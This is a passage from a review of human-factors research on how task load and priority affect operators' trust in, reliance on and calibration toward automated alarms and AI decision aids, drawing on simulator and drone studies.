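A competing explanation is that judging an alarm takes mental effort. The operator has to notice the warning, check the gauges, remember whether the warning was true and combine this with earlier warnings. A busy operator may see the warning and the gauges but have too little mental capacity left to remember the result and combine it with earlier ones.

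Yamani and Horrey (2018) provide a framework for this idea in *A theoretical model of human-automation interaction grounded in resource allocation policy*. Their model, developed for automated driving, is based on people's attentional resources and their policy for allocating them. Sato applies similar reasoning to the alarm. Operators need attention to form a mental model of how it behaves, and a demanding task may not leave them enough.

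This account fits the fall in process-based trust under high task load, because that kind of trust depends on understanding the alarm. It fits less well with the interruption experiment, in which extra radio messages gave participants more to do but did not detectably lower their trust.

Sato and colleagues explain the effect of priority by adding that attention can be more or less mobile. In their view, the instruction to put tracking first stopped participants from moving attention to the alarm. They do not explain why these participants' trust stayed the same as task load rose, but presumably tracking already took so much of their attention that a harder task left little less for the alarm. The equal-priority group had spare attention under low load and lost some of it under high load.

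The eye movements do not support this explanation. If the instruction had fixed attention on tracking, task load should have shifted gaze less in the tracking-priority group than in the equal-priority group. The test for this difference was inconclusive for the tracking display (Bayes factor 1/1.42), and the data for the monitoring display somewhat favored no difference. The explanation could still be right, since mental capacity is not the same as eye movements, but the experiment did not measure capacity separately.

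Sato and colleagues also cite Young and Stanton (2002), who proposed that people's attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands too little of them. This theory does little to explain the results. It would predict the worst judgement of the alarm in the easiest condition, but average trust was highest there. The theory may not apply, because participants managing three tasks at once were probably not underloaded.

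### Crediting or blaming the alarm

Operators might also judge the alarm by how well they themselves are doing. The Chancey questionnaire may encourage this because every statement in it includes the phrase "perform well".

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) proposes that trust is subject to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turn out. In its example, a clinical decision system correctly diagnoses two patients. If one patient recovered and the other did not, people might give the system more credit for the first diagnosis, although both were correct.

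Another possible explanation in the study is a contrast effect, in which people judge one thing by comparing it with another. This could work in the opposite direction in the simulator, since participants who think they are steering badly might be impressed by the alarm.

The blame account's prediction for the 2022 experiment depends on how participants judged their steering. If they compared it with their target, both groups saw it worsen by a similar amount. The equal-priority group went from 1.8 standard deviations better than the target under low task load to 0.6 worse under high load, and the tracking-priority group went from 0.7 better to 2.0 worse. Trust should therefore have fallen in both groups, and slightly more in the tracking-priority group, but that group's trust did not change.

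Participants had no live feedback, so they may not have known how badly they missed the target. If they instead judged their steering by how far the target drifted from the centre, trust should have been lowest in the equal-priority group under high task load, where steering was worst. It was lowest there. But this version also wrongly predicts that trust would be highest in the tracking-priority group under low task load, and that it would fall in that group as tracking became harder.

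The researchers could run a first test of the blame account with data they already have, because the workload questionnaire asks participants to rate their own performance after each block. If the account is right, the participants whose self-ratings fell most between blocks should also have lost the most trust in the alarm.

### Trusting the alarm because it is needed

In the 2019 experiment, participants threatened with a repeat session may have trusted the alarm more at high task load because they needed it more. Sato and colleagues point out that the threat did not measurably change how participants divided their attention. A rise in trust without a measurable change in attention is difficult to explain with the sampling account, although the evidence that trust rose was weak.

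Need for the alarm cannot alone explain the pattern of trust in the 2022 experiment. Operators depend most on the alarm when they have to track accurately and have little time to watch the gauges, so need should have been greatest in the tracking-priority group under high task load and least in the equal-priority group under low load. But average trust was highest in the equal-priority group under low load, and that group's trust fell as the task became harder.

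A greater need for the alarm could still have offset a loss of trust that had another cause. Under high task load, tracking-priority participants may have trusted the alarm less because they saw less of it, but also trusted it more because they depended on it more. These effects could have canceled out in that group, while the first was stronger in the equal-priority group. This explanation fits the results, but it could fit almost any pattern if we can choose the strength of each effect afterwards. Participants in the 2022 study faced no threat, so it is unclear how much they cared about missing their target.

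The table below ranks the four conditions by the performance-based trust each account predicts, with 1 as the highest. These rankings follow from the reasoning above; the researchers did not publish them.

| Account | Equal-priority, low load | Equal-priority, high load | Tracking-priority, low load | Tracking-priority, high load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Limited capacity, with attention fixed by the instruction | 1 | 2 | Joint 3 | Joint 3 |
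| Blame, judged against the target | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Blame, judged by tracking error | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Need | 4 | Joint 2 | Joint 2 | 1 |
| Actual rank (average score) | 1 (45.5) | 4 (40.4) | Joint 2 (42.8) | Joint 2 (42.8) |

No account predicts the full order, but chance differences between two groups of 17 people could easily change that order. The changes within each group are better evidence. Only the limited-capacity account predicts that trust would fall in the equal-priority group and stay the same in the other. However, Sato and colleagues added the idea of fixed attention after seeing the results, which weakens this support.

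### An experiment to separate the accounts

A better test would change one suspected cause at a time. All participants would work at both levels of task load under the equal-priority instruction, because trust fell under that instruction. Each participant would have a separate tracking target for each level of load, so that both targets were equally demanding. One group would repeat the 2022 conditions, and four other groups would each have one change to those conditions.

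| Change to the experiment | Sampling | Limited capacity | Blame | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages beside the tracking target show whether each warning was true and, once a minute, confirm that the alarm has missed nothing | Trust no longer falls | Trust still falls | Trust still falls | No change |
| The same messages appear, and the target stops moving for a few seconds each time | Trust no longer falls | Trust no longer falls | Trust still falls | No change |
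| Participants receive equally good tracking scores after both blocks, however well they steered | Trust still falls | Trust still falls | Trust no longer falls | No change |
| Participants have to stay longer if they miss engine faults | Trust still falls | Trust still falls | Trust still falls | Trust falls less, or rises |

The first two changes help distinguish failing to see the information from failing to understand it. Putting messages beside the target lets participants see them without looking away, but a busy participant may still not take them in. Stopping the target gives participants time to understand the messages. The third change involves deception, so the researchers would have to explain it to participants afterwards.

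After each block, participants would also estimate how many of every ten warnings were true. If their trust fell but their estimates did not, they would have found the alarm less useful without misjudging it, and the sampling account would be wrong. Once one explanation had passed these tests, the researchers could repeat the relevant comparison with the tracking-priority instruction to test whether priority affects trust in the same way.

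The experiment would have to be much larger than the earlier ones. The fall of 5.1 points in 2022 may be an overestimate because it comes from only 17 people, so a prudent plan would assume a fall half that size. Individual changes in trust had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so each group would need about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting that a change had removed the fall, or about 425 people in all.

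## Reliance: how busy operators use and monitor automation

Participants in the Old Dominion experiments had to answer every warning, whatever they thought of the alarm. Operators elsewhere can usually ignore a warning, act on it without checking, or leave a whole task to the automation while they do something else. When researchers allow these choices, busier people often rely on automation more, even though they tend to give it lower trust ratings when their manual task is harder.

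Researchers use the words "reliance" and "compliance" inconsistently, and a higher task load can increase some of the behaviours these words refer to and decrease others.

### Missing the automation's failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people with other work to do can monitor automation too little. Forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions while automation handled the monitoring task. The automation's reliability was the share of malfunctions it detected, so all its failures were misses, which participants were supposed to catch themselves. Reliability stayed either low or high throughout for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

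When participants also had to steer and manage fuel by hand, they caught 33% of the automation's failures if its reliability was constant and 82% if it alternated. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied. Participants relied on the automation in the narrow sense that they took its silence to mean the gauges were normal.

Participants seem to have stopped checking the automation only when they had competing tasks and it behaved predictably. The manual tasks cannot have made the failures impossible to catch, because participants whose automation alternated in reliability did the same tasks and caught most of them. Steady reliability did not impair detection in participants who had no other tasks.

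The difference between constant and variable reliability appeared only after about 20 minutes, the length of a whole block in the Old Dominion experiments, so those blocks may have been too short for complacency to develop. Even if it did develop, it would not have caused anyone to miss a fault, because the alarm in those experiments caught every one.

Automation in a real cockpit fails far less often than it did in this experiment. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore tested whether people would notice a single failure in a session. Participants were more likely to miss it if they had other tasks, or if it came late in the session. The decline resembles the loss of vigilance in people watching for any rare signal, so growing trust in the automation may not be the cause.

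In Bailey and Scerbo's experiment, poor monitoring was associated with higher trust, as one would expect when the automation itself is more reliable. When only the operator's other tasks change, people may check the automation less for reasons other than greater trust in it.

### Whether it is a mistake to check rarely

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor industrial systems, objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator with several displays cannot watch them all at once, and so will miss some failures even with the best strategy. In Moray's view, researchers can call an operator complacent only if the operator checks a display less often than the best strategy requires.

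If a failure stays visible for 10 seconds, an operator who glances at the gauges every 30 seconds will catch a third of the failures, while one who glances every 12 seconds will catch 83%. Over ten minutes, that is 20 glances for the first operator and 50 for the second. These intervals are hypothetical, but they give almost the same detection rates as in the 1993 experiment.

Whether the 30 extra glances are worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. On average, they will reveal half a failure if it fails once in ten minutes, and four failures if it fails eight times. An operator whose steering suffers with every glance could reasonably decide to make the extra checks only in the second case.

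This objection applies to much of the research on complacency, but it does not easily explain the 1993 result. The average reliability of the alternating automation was about the same as the average across the two constant versions. If participants had adjusted their checking only to the average number of failures, they should have detected failures at similar rates with alternating and constant automation.

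A defender of Moray could reply that changing reliability is a good reason to check more often, since the operator needs to find out whether the automation has got worse. Detection rates cannot settle the matter because they do not measure how often participants looked at the gauges. To judge whether participants looked too little, researchers would also need to work out how often they should have looked.

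### The cutoff near 70% reliability

An unreliable aid can leave people worse off than no aid because they often don't ignore it, even though they could. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, collected 35 comparisons from 20 studies of automation that diagnoses problems. They fitted a line relating the automation's reliability in each comparison to how much better or worse people performed with it than without it.

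People generally did better with automation than without it when its reliability was above about 70%, and worse when it was below that. Reliability affected performance more when workload was high, which Wickens and Dixon interpreted as a sign that busy people depend on automation more.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a study of cockpit alerts, gives a similar reliability threshold of about 75%. The study also reports that people depend on automation less as its reliability falls, but may continue to depend on it below the threshold, when they would do better to ignore it. When automation is highly reliable, they depend on it too little, so they perform better than they would alone but not as well as if they depended on it completely.

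The 70% figure for the Old Dominion alarm is right at the cutoff, but it leaves out the times the alarm was correctly silent, which researchers who study diagnostic aids commonly count. Counting them would put the alarm above the cutoff, but the experiment did not divide the session into trials, so any exact figure would be arbitrary.

The same problem affects comparisons between other alarms. The 75% threshold corresponds to a *d*′ of 1.35, where *d*′ measures how well an alarm distinguishes faults from normal operation:

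*d*′ = *z*(share of faults that bring a warning) − *z*(share of normal occasions that bring a warning)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. An alarm that catches 75% of faults and gives a false warning on 25% of normal occasions has a *d*′ of 0.675 − (−0.675), or 1.35. An alarm that makes mostly one kind of mistake can have the same percentage of correct decisions but a different *d*′. The percentage also doesn't show whether the mistakes are misses or false alarms, which affect operators' behaviour differently.

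### False alarms and misses when the operator is busy

Joachim Meyer theorized that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance in the narrow sense. An operator who has heard many false alarms will respond slowly to the next warning. One who knows that the alarm misses faults will keep checking the gauges while it is silent, leaving less attention for other tasks.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone. The pilots flew to targets and reported what they saw there, searched for camouflaged objects on the way, and watched gauges for system failures. Ten failures, each lasting 30 seconds, occurred over the session, some while the pilot was only steering (low workload) and others while the pilot was inspecting a target (high workload).

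One group had no alert, and a second had an auditory alert that was always right. The other two groups had an alert that was 60% reliable. In one of these groups it gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and in the other it missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers told pilots whether their alert was perfect and, if not, which kind of error was more common.

| Measure | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
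|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures caught, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Time spent looking at the gauges, low workload | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

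At low workload, even the 60% reliable alerts were useful, because pilots responded sooner and missed nothing. At high workload, pilots whose alert tended to give false alarms caught fewer than half the failures, while those with no alert caught 92%. Whether the same alert was better than none therefore depended on workload, so a 70% reliability cutoff can only be an average over such situations.

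The eye movements mostly fit Meyer's theory. When an alert sounded while pilots were busy, those who had experienced more false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared with 4 seconds for those who had experienced more misses. While the alert was silent, pilots who expected misses spent the most time looking at the gauges. They also seemed to find fewer camouflaged objects (61%, compared with 89% for pilots with no alert), though the evidence for differences between the groups was weak.

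As an exception, pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert spent about twice as much time looking at the gauges as those with the perfect alert, although their alert missed only one failure in ten. They did not clearly spend less time looking than pilots with no alert at all. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made these pilots suspicious of the system in general, even when it was silent.

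The researchers also calculated that pilots in this group kept examining the gauges for several seconds after first looking at them, to check that the warning was true. The calculation compares average response times with average delays before the first look. It is unreliable because, in the group with no alert, the average first look came after 19 seconds and the average response after 11.5, which is impossible if both averages describe the same events. The groups were also small, with about eight pilots each in some comparisons, and pilots in the false-alarm group heard only three false alarms.

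*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a more sensitive test. Thirty-two students steered with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and the researchers told them to give both tasks equal priority. After 20 practice trials, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure. One group had no automated aid and another had a perfect one. Two more groups each had an aid that was right on 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%.

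| In 80 trials | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with a warning | 40 | 8 |
| Failures without a warning | 0 | 32 |
| Warnings without a failure | 32 | 0 |
| Correct silences | 8 | 40 |

Students with the miss-prone aid relied on it very little. They acted on every warning, but they also caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed, compared with 33% in the complacency experiment. They probably did better because they knew that their aid would miss failures, because it missed four out of five, and because each failure stayed on the gauge until they noticed it or the trial ended. But distrusting the aid also led them to report a failure on about 18% of the trials in which nothing was wrong, compared with 7% for students with the perfect aid.

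False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were worse at distinguishing failures from normal operation than those with the miss-prone aid (*d*′ of 2.04 versus 2.61), and they accepted 35% of the false alarms as real. They also steered worse than the other groups before any warning had sounded, with an average tracking error of 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone aid and about 100 to 130 for the other two groups. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance.

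Students may also have steered poorly because they were preparing for the next warning, without doubting the aid's silence. The false-alarm-prone aid gave a warning on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Students could expect to need the gauge almost every time, so it made sense to start reading it before the warning came. This explanation might also help to reconcile the result with the experiment by Chancey, Handley and colleagues, in which the rate of false alarms affected compliance but not reliance.

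A high workload seems to make people slower to answer an alarm, especially one with a record of false warnings. Bliss and Dunn (2000), who studied how people respond to alarms they mistrust, also found that people responded worse as the main task became more demanding. In the 2022 trust experiment, participants took half a second longer to answer a true warning under high task load. In these studies, answering the alarm properly meant interrupting other work to look at something else. When automation could take over some of the work, a higher workload has had the opposite effect.

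### Drone operators with an AI system

Alami and colleagues tested how workload and priority affect the use of an AI system that supports one of several tasks. Each of their 30 drone operators worked under all six combinations of three workload levels and two priority levels for the AI-assisted task.

The system alerted participants to problems, but it sometimes missed one, and many of its alerts were false. It could also reroute drones automatically and provide "Level 1" explanations, which contained only basic perceptual information. The researchers recorded how accurately participants did the tasks, how often they used the rerouting and the explanations, and how well they noticed the system's misses and false alerts.

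"Reliance" here means using the AI system in general, including acting on its alerts, which Wickens and colleagues would call compliance. This makes it almost the opposite of the narrow sense, in which an operator relies on an alarm while it is silent.

As workload increased, participants did worse on the AI-assisted task, relied on the system more, and verified fewer of its alerts despite the high rate of false alerts. Reliance rose most when the AI-assisted task had low priority. Participants' use of the explanations depended on priority but not on workload, so those who had stopped verifying alerts do not seem to have used the explanations as a quicker check.

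The effect of priority makes sense if operators protect their performance on the most important task. A busy operator who has to neglect something will presumably choose a low-priority task, and the AI system lets them do so without abandoning it. In the 2022 experiment, participants told to put tracking first also paid less attention to the automated task, but their alarm could not act for them. They responded to its warnings later and made more errors.

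Alami and colleagues call the greater reliance on alerts "proper offloading", a generous description given that operators checked fewer alerts from a system that was often wrong. In the dissertation *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, which covers two experiments and a case study, Alami concludes less favourably that high workload and low priority impair the proper use of such systems. Both descriptions could be accurate, because leaving the alerts to the system gives operators time for more important work but also leads them to act unnecessarily on more false alerts.

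Alami also found that training reduced blind reliance on AI recommendations, and that real-time training based on the AI's explanations could be as effective as traditional guided training. If training can change how people use the system, having too much to do does not by itself make unverified use unavoidable.

### Army aviators who could hand over any task

The study by Ranes and colleagues measured trust and use in the same people. Its 17 US Army aviators averaged almost 2,200 flight hours and were much more experienced than the students in most of this research. They could switch on the automation for any task at any time, and if they did badly on a task, an on-screen prompt suggested switching it on.

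Ranes and colleagues define reliance as the share of time the automation was on. They call it delegation when an aviator switched the automation on unprompted, and compliance when the aviator did so after a prompt. Accepting the prompt hands a task to the automation, whereas complying with an engine alarm gives the operator something extra to do.

Neither the aviators' ratings of the automation nor their general tendency to trust automation predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they delegated a task or whether they followed a prompt. They answered six questions about their general tendency before the first trial and rated the automation on the Jian checklist after each trial. Aviators with a stronger general tendency to trust automation gave it higher ratings (*p* = 0.047).

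Workload did predict compliance. Aviators rated their workload at intervals during each simulator trial, and the average rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Ranes and colleagues interpret following the prompts as a practical way for busy aviators to save attention. The first analysis gave a *p*-value below 0.001, but a method better suited to small samples gave 0.036, so the evidence is weaker than it first appeared. The researchers also did not control these ratings, so something else, such as a task going badly, may have both raised workload and made the prompt more attractive.

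Delegation depended on the task. With 17 aviators and four trials each, there were 68 opportunities to hand over each one.

| Task | Trials in which the aviator delegated it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanks | 59 of 68 | 87% |
| Tracking | 51 of 68 | 75% |
| Radio messages | 25 of 68 | 37% |
| Monitoring | 24 of 68 | 35% |

The aviators mostly handed over the tasks that needed frequent adjustment. They were least likely to hand over monitoring, the only task automated in the Old Dominion experiments. Handing over steering saves an operator much more effort than handing over the watching of gauges that only occasionally show a fault.

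The automation's reliability had no detectable effect on how much the aviators used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that 70% and 90% reliability may both have seemed good enough. The aviators may also not have had time to notice the difference in a five-minute trial.

Trust may still influence use, despite the "belief-behavior gap" that Ranes and colleagues describe. Their study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. With 17 people, a conventional test has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between two scores only if it is at least about 0.6. Aviators also gave one trust rating for the whole trial, which covered four automated tasks, so the ratings can't explain why someone delegated the fuel tanks but not the radio.

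The measure of reliance also has problems. The software could force a handover, and any time that followed would be weak evidence of the aviator's choice. Delegation led to more sustained use than compliance did partly because of the design. Prompts appeared only after performance had dropped, so an aviator who waited for one had less of the trial left in which to use the automation.

Greater use of the automation was associated with better performance, by about one point on the task score for every additional 10% of the time it was on. It was not associated with lower workload ratings (*p* = 0.957). Ranes and colleagues think that the aviators still felt responsible for checking the automation. But if the aviators tended to switch it on when they were already busy, that could have hidden any reduction in workload.

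### How use can rise while trust falls

Operators can trust automation less and still use it more. Lee and See treat trust as one of several influences on use, and a busy operator has less time for the alternatives to automation.

In an example with invented numbers, an operator can either act on a warning immediately or first check whether it is true. Acting on a false warning wastes 10 units of effort. Checking takes 2 units at low task load and 4 at high task load, because the tracking target drifts further during the check.

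| | Low task load | High task load |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's estimate that a warning is true | 70% | 65% |
| Expected cost of acting without a check | 30% of 10 = 3.0 | 35% of 10 = 3.5 |
| Cost of a check | 2 | 4 |
| Cheaper choice | Check first | Act without a check |

At high task load, the operator trusts the alarm less, yet stops verifying its warnings. Lower trust makes checking slightly more worthwhile, but the added burden of each check has a larger effect.

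The same reasoning can explain why load affects different behaviours differently. When the manual work becomes harder, people seem to favour whichever response interrupts it least. That means accepting the automation's help when it can do something for them, but responding late or not at all to an alarm that requires them to look at a gauge.

| Study | Behaviour | Name in the study | With a higher load |
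|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Leaving the gauges to the automation | Complacency | More missed failures |
| Wickens and colleagues | Answering an alert about the gauges | Compliance | Slower, above all after false alarms |
| Sato and colleagues, 2022 | Answering a warning, as instructed | Response time | Half a second slower |
| Alami and colleagues | Using the AI system and its alerts | Reliance | More use, fewer checks |
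| Ranes and colleagues | Accepting an offer to take over a task | Compliance | More likely when rated workload was higher |

This explanation fits the direction of all five results, but nobody designed these experiments to test it. The tasks, the automation and the meaning of "load" differ between them. The aviators' workload ratings also fit it poorly, because they provide no evidence that handing over a task made the work feel easier.

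Trust can still matter when the automation itself changes. In the experiment by Chancey, Handley and colleagues, trust ratings helped to explain why people complied less with an alarm that gave more false warnings. The extra false warnings gave participants a reason both to trust the alarm less and to use it less. When only the manual task changes, the alarm is as reliable as before, and operators' reasons for using it have more to do with time and effort.

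The experiments in which a harder manual task lowered trust required participants to answer every warning. Alami and colleagues found that workload raised use, but they did not measure trust. The evidence therefore shows neither a conflict between research on trust and research on use nor both effects occurring together. Researchers could look for both effects together in the Old Dominion simulator by letting participants answer a warning without first checking the gauges, and recording how often they did so at each level of task load.

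## Calibration: whether trust matches what the automation can do

Operators who use automation more when they are busy may be making a mistake or making good use of a helpful system. To tell which, researchers need to know whether the operators' trust is well calibrated, meaning that it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust, which exceeds the automation's capability, can lead to misuse, where people depend on automation that is likely to be wrong. Undertrust, which falls short of that capability, can lead to disuse, where people reject automation that would have helped.

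The experiments on task load compared trust ratings between conditions, so they can show that trust fell, but not whether it moved closer to the right level or further away.

### Calibration and resolution

In a hypothetical example, three operators use an alarm during two periods. In one period, 60% of its warnings are true, and in the other, 90% are true. After each period, the operators estimate the share of warnings that were true.

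| Operator | Estimate when 60% are true | Estimate when 90% are true | Change in estimate per point of change in reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 1 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| C | 45% | 75% | 1 |

Operator A is well calibrated in both periods. Operator B's trust does not change, so B overtrusts the alarm when it is poor and undertrusts it when it is good. Operator C's trust rises by as much as the alarm improves but stays 15 points too low.

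The last column shows resolution, Lee and See's term for how far trust changes when the automation's capability changes. Operator B has no resolution, and C has as much as A. If the alarm had always been 75% reliable, B would have looked perfectly calibrated. Researchers who test only one level of reliability therefore cannot distinguish people who have judged the alarm correctly from people who would trust any alarm to the same degree.

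The Old Dominion experiments on task load all used a 70% reliable alarm, so they don't measure resolution. In the later experiment with a planning task, participants rated 70% reliable automation lower than perfect automation, which shows that their trust had some resolution, at least for a large difference in reliability.

The army aviators used 70% and 90% reliable automation similarly, which could be a sign of low resolution. But Ranes and colleagues approximated these percentages by changing how quickly the automation responded and how closely it controlled each task, so the difference may have been hard to see.

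Small changes in reliability are hard to detect, even with full attention. An aid that drops from 90% to 80% reliable makes an average of 4 errors in 20 decisions instead of 2, but an aid that is still 90% reliable has about a 13% chance of making at least 4. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses when 60 people reported that an aid had become less reliable, over periods of 20 to 100 trials. The aid's reliability fell by 5% or 10% in some conditions and stayed the same in others. The conditions without a fall are needed to measure how often people report a change that has not happened.

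### Why a score of 42 is neither too high nor too low

A score of 42 out of 60 for performance-based trust is 70% of the maximum, but it appears to match a 70% reliable alarm only because of how the scale is numbered. The lowest possible score is 5, so a score 70% of the way from the bottom to the top would be 43.5. On the Jian checklist, the same position would be 62.4 out of 84, or 74% of the maximum.

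The alarm also has no single reliability figure to compare with the trust score, because it caught every fault but only 70% of its warnings were true.

Participants with different beliefs can arrive at 42. One might correctly think that seven in ten warnings are true. Another might think that nine in ten are true but find the alarm of little help while steering. A third might think that only five in ten are true but value an alarm that never misses a fault.

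Testing a better alarm as well would not show whether trust matches what the alarm can do. If people gave a 90% reliable alarm an average trust rating of 48 and a 70% reliable one an average of 42, their ratings would show some resolution, since trust was higher for the more reliable alarm, but both groups might still overestimate their alarm.

The same limit applies when trust changes but reliability does not. In 2022, the equal-priority group trusted the alarm less at high task load than at low. High task load caused undertrust if the group's trust was accurate at low load, but corrected overtrust if it was accurate at high load.

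Both ratings could even be appropriate, because an alarm that keeps interrupting the steering may really be less helpful when the steering is harder.

### Measuring calibration

The simplest test is to ask participants how many of every ten warnings were true and compare their answers with the real number. A separate question should cover missed faults. Researchers also need to check individual answers, not only the average. If seven of every ten warnings were true, and half the participants say five while the other half say nine, the average is exactly right but every participant is wrong by two.

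*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) uses such estimates to study both calibration and sensitivity to differences in reliability. It varies how much people see of a decision aid and how noticeable the aid's errors are. Both factors are relevant to the explanation that busy operators trust an alarm less because they see less of what it does.

Researchers can also infer people's beliefs from their decisions. *Learning to Trust* (2026) gave people advice from an AI system along with its stated confidence, then used a statistical model to estimate how accurate they thought the AI was at each confidence level. By the fiftieth trial, these inferred beliefs closely followed the AI's true accuracy even when the AI was overconfident or underconfident, which showed that people had learned to correct for misleading confidence levels.

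This method depends on the model's assumptions about how beliefs lead to choices. It would be risky in the flight simulator, where a participant may ignore a warning for lack of time. A model that leaves out workload would count this as a lack of trust.

A different approach compares how people use automation when it is right and when it is wrong. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) defines overtrust as accepting incorrect AI recommendations and undertrust as rejecting correct ones. Its authors point out that some experiments show the AI's suggestion immediately, while others ask people to submit their own decision first. Without that initial decision, researchers can't tell whether someone who accepts a wrong suggestion changed their mind because of it or would have made the same mistake alone.

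By this measure, an operator can appear to overtrust an alarm despite having accurate beliefs about it. Suppose an operator knows that 28 of 40 warnings are true but cannot check them, and that acting on a false warning does as much harm as ignoring a true one. The best policy is to act on all 40 warnings, which is right 28 times. Trying to match the alarm's reliability by acting on a random 70% of warnings would be right only about 23 times. But an operator who follows the better policy accepts all 12 false warnings, and so appears to overtrust the alarm.

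Some researchers define calibration by its results. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses an algorithm that learns from past outcomes when a person should follow an AI system and when they should decide alone. It measures calibration by how much the algorithm improves performance, and does not try to uncover what people think or feel about the AI. This is useful for designing a system, but much less useful for learning whether high task load distorts an operator's opinion of it.

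Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, also infer miscalibration from behaviour. Their method monitors when people use automation and, if their use seems inappropriate, prompts them to reconsider. They tested it with 116 people who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. The reliability of the drone's automatic inspection could change with the weather. Such prompts require a good estimate of the automation's current reliability, which designers may not have for a real alarm.

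*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring trust, reliance and capability separately and comparing them. In the planned experiment, people sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt with a robot that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. Participants choose the robot's share of the work and report their trust after every 20 pieces.

The design avoids many of the problems with questionnaire scores, but matching reliance perfectly to capability would not always be sensible. The researchers set the belt's speed so that each participant can sort about 80% of the pieces alone. Giving the robot the remaining 20% could be a good choice at all three levels of capability, even though that share matches only the lowest level.

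Questionnaires remain useful for detecting changes in trust. In *Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues, 2025), 228 people made stock-market investments with a simulated AI system. Only the questionnaires were sensitive to changes in trust, while games in which people acted on their trust measured changes in reliance. Neither result shows that people's trust was accurate.

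Asking people whether their trust is appropriate does not establish whether it is. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* studies perceived calibration, which is how far users believe their trust fits a system's performance, and acknowledges that high trust can coexist with poor calibration. Someone who greatly overestimates an alarm may still feel sure they have judged it correctly.

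### Calibration and performance

Researchers are interested in calibration largely because they expect people with accurate trust to perform better. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, tested this with an automated aid whose reliability rose or fell through 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% over successive blocks. Calibration was only weakly related to how well people did the task and how well they detected the aid's failures.

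The narrow range of reliability may partly explain this, because a mistaken estimate of reliability harms performance only if it leads to a different decision. The aid was always well above the rough 70% cutoff for useful automation, so people could respond to it in much the same way whether they thought it was 80% or 95% reliable.

Suppose acting on a false warning wastes 10 units of effort and checking a warning takes 2. Checking is worthwhile whenever the operator thinks that more than 20% of warnings are false. With a 70% reliable alarm, an operator who estimates its reliability at 55% will check every warning, just like one who estimates it correctly. An operator who estimates 85% is also off by 15 points but will not check.

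Knowing an aid's overall reliability also doesn't tell an operator which of its recommendations are wrong. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues showing that displaying an AI system's confidence could calibrate people's trust, but that calibration alone did not guarantee that the person and the AI performed better together. It also cites research showing that how much a person should trust an aid depends on how likely the person is to be right. For example, if two people know that an aid is 70% reliable, the one who is right 60% of the time alone should usually follow it, and the one who is right 85% of the time usually should not.

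Good performance is equally weak evidence of good calibration, especially when participants have to answer every warning whatever they think of the alarm.

### How load could distort the updating of trust

A busy operator might take longer to learn how reliable an alarm is, or might misjudge it. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines whether, in AI-assisted decision making, cognitive load (the mental demand on a person) affects only some of the ways people update their trust from one trial to the next. Its subtitle reports "evidence for selective pathway effects".

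A simple model shows why it matters whether the effect is selective. Let *T* be an operator's estimate of the chance that a warning is true. After each true warning, *T* moves a fraction *a* of the way towards 100%. After each false alarm, it moves a fraction *b* of the way towards zero. If a share *p* of the warnings is true, the estimate will eventually fluctuate around

*T* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

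With the 70% reliable alarm, the results are as follows. They assume that *a* and *b* are equal at low task load.

| Effect of high task load | Where the estimate settles |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Halves the response to both kinds of warning | 70%, but more slowly |
| Halves only the response to true warnings | 54% |
| Halves only the response to false alarms | 82% |

If operators were only slower to learn overall, their trust would eventually become accurate, though a 20-minute block might end before it did. A selective effect would cause lasting undertrust or overtrust.

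The sampling account does not explain why seeing less of an alarm should lower trust rather than raise it. A lower level of trust would make sense if load mainly weakened people's response to correct behaviour. But the 2026 study concerns AI advice, and its selective effects may differ for an engine alarm.

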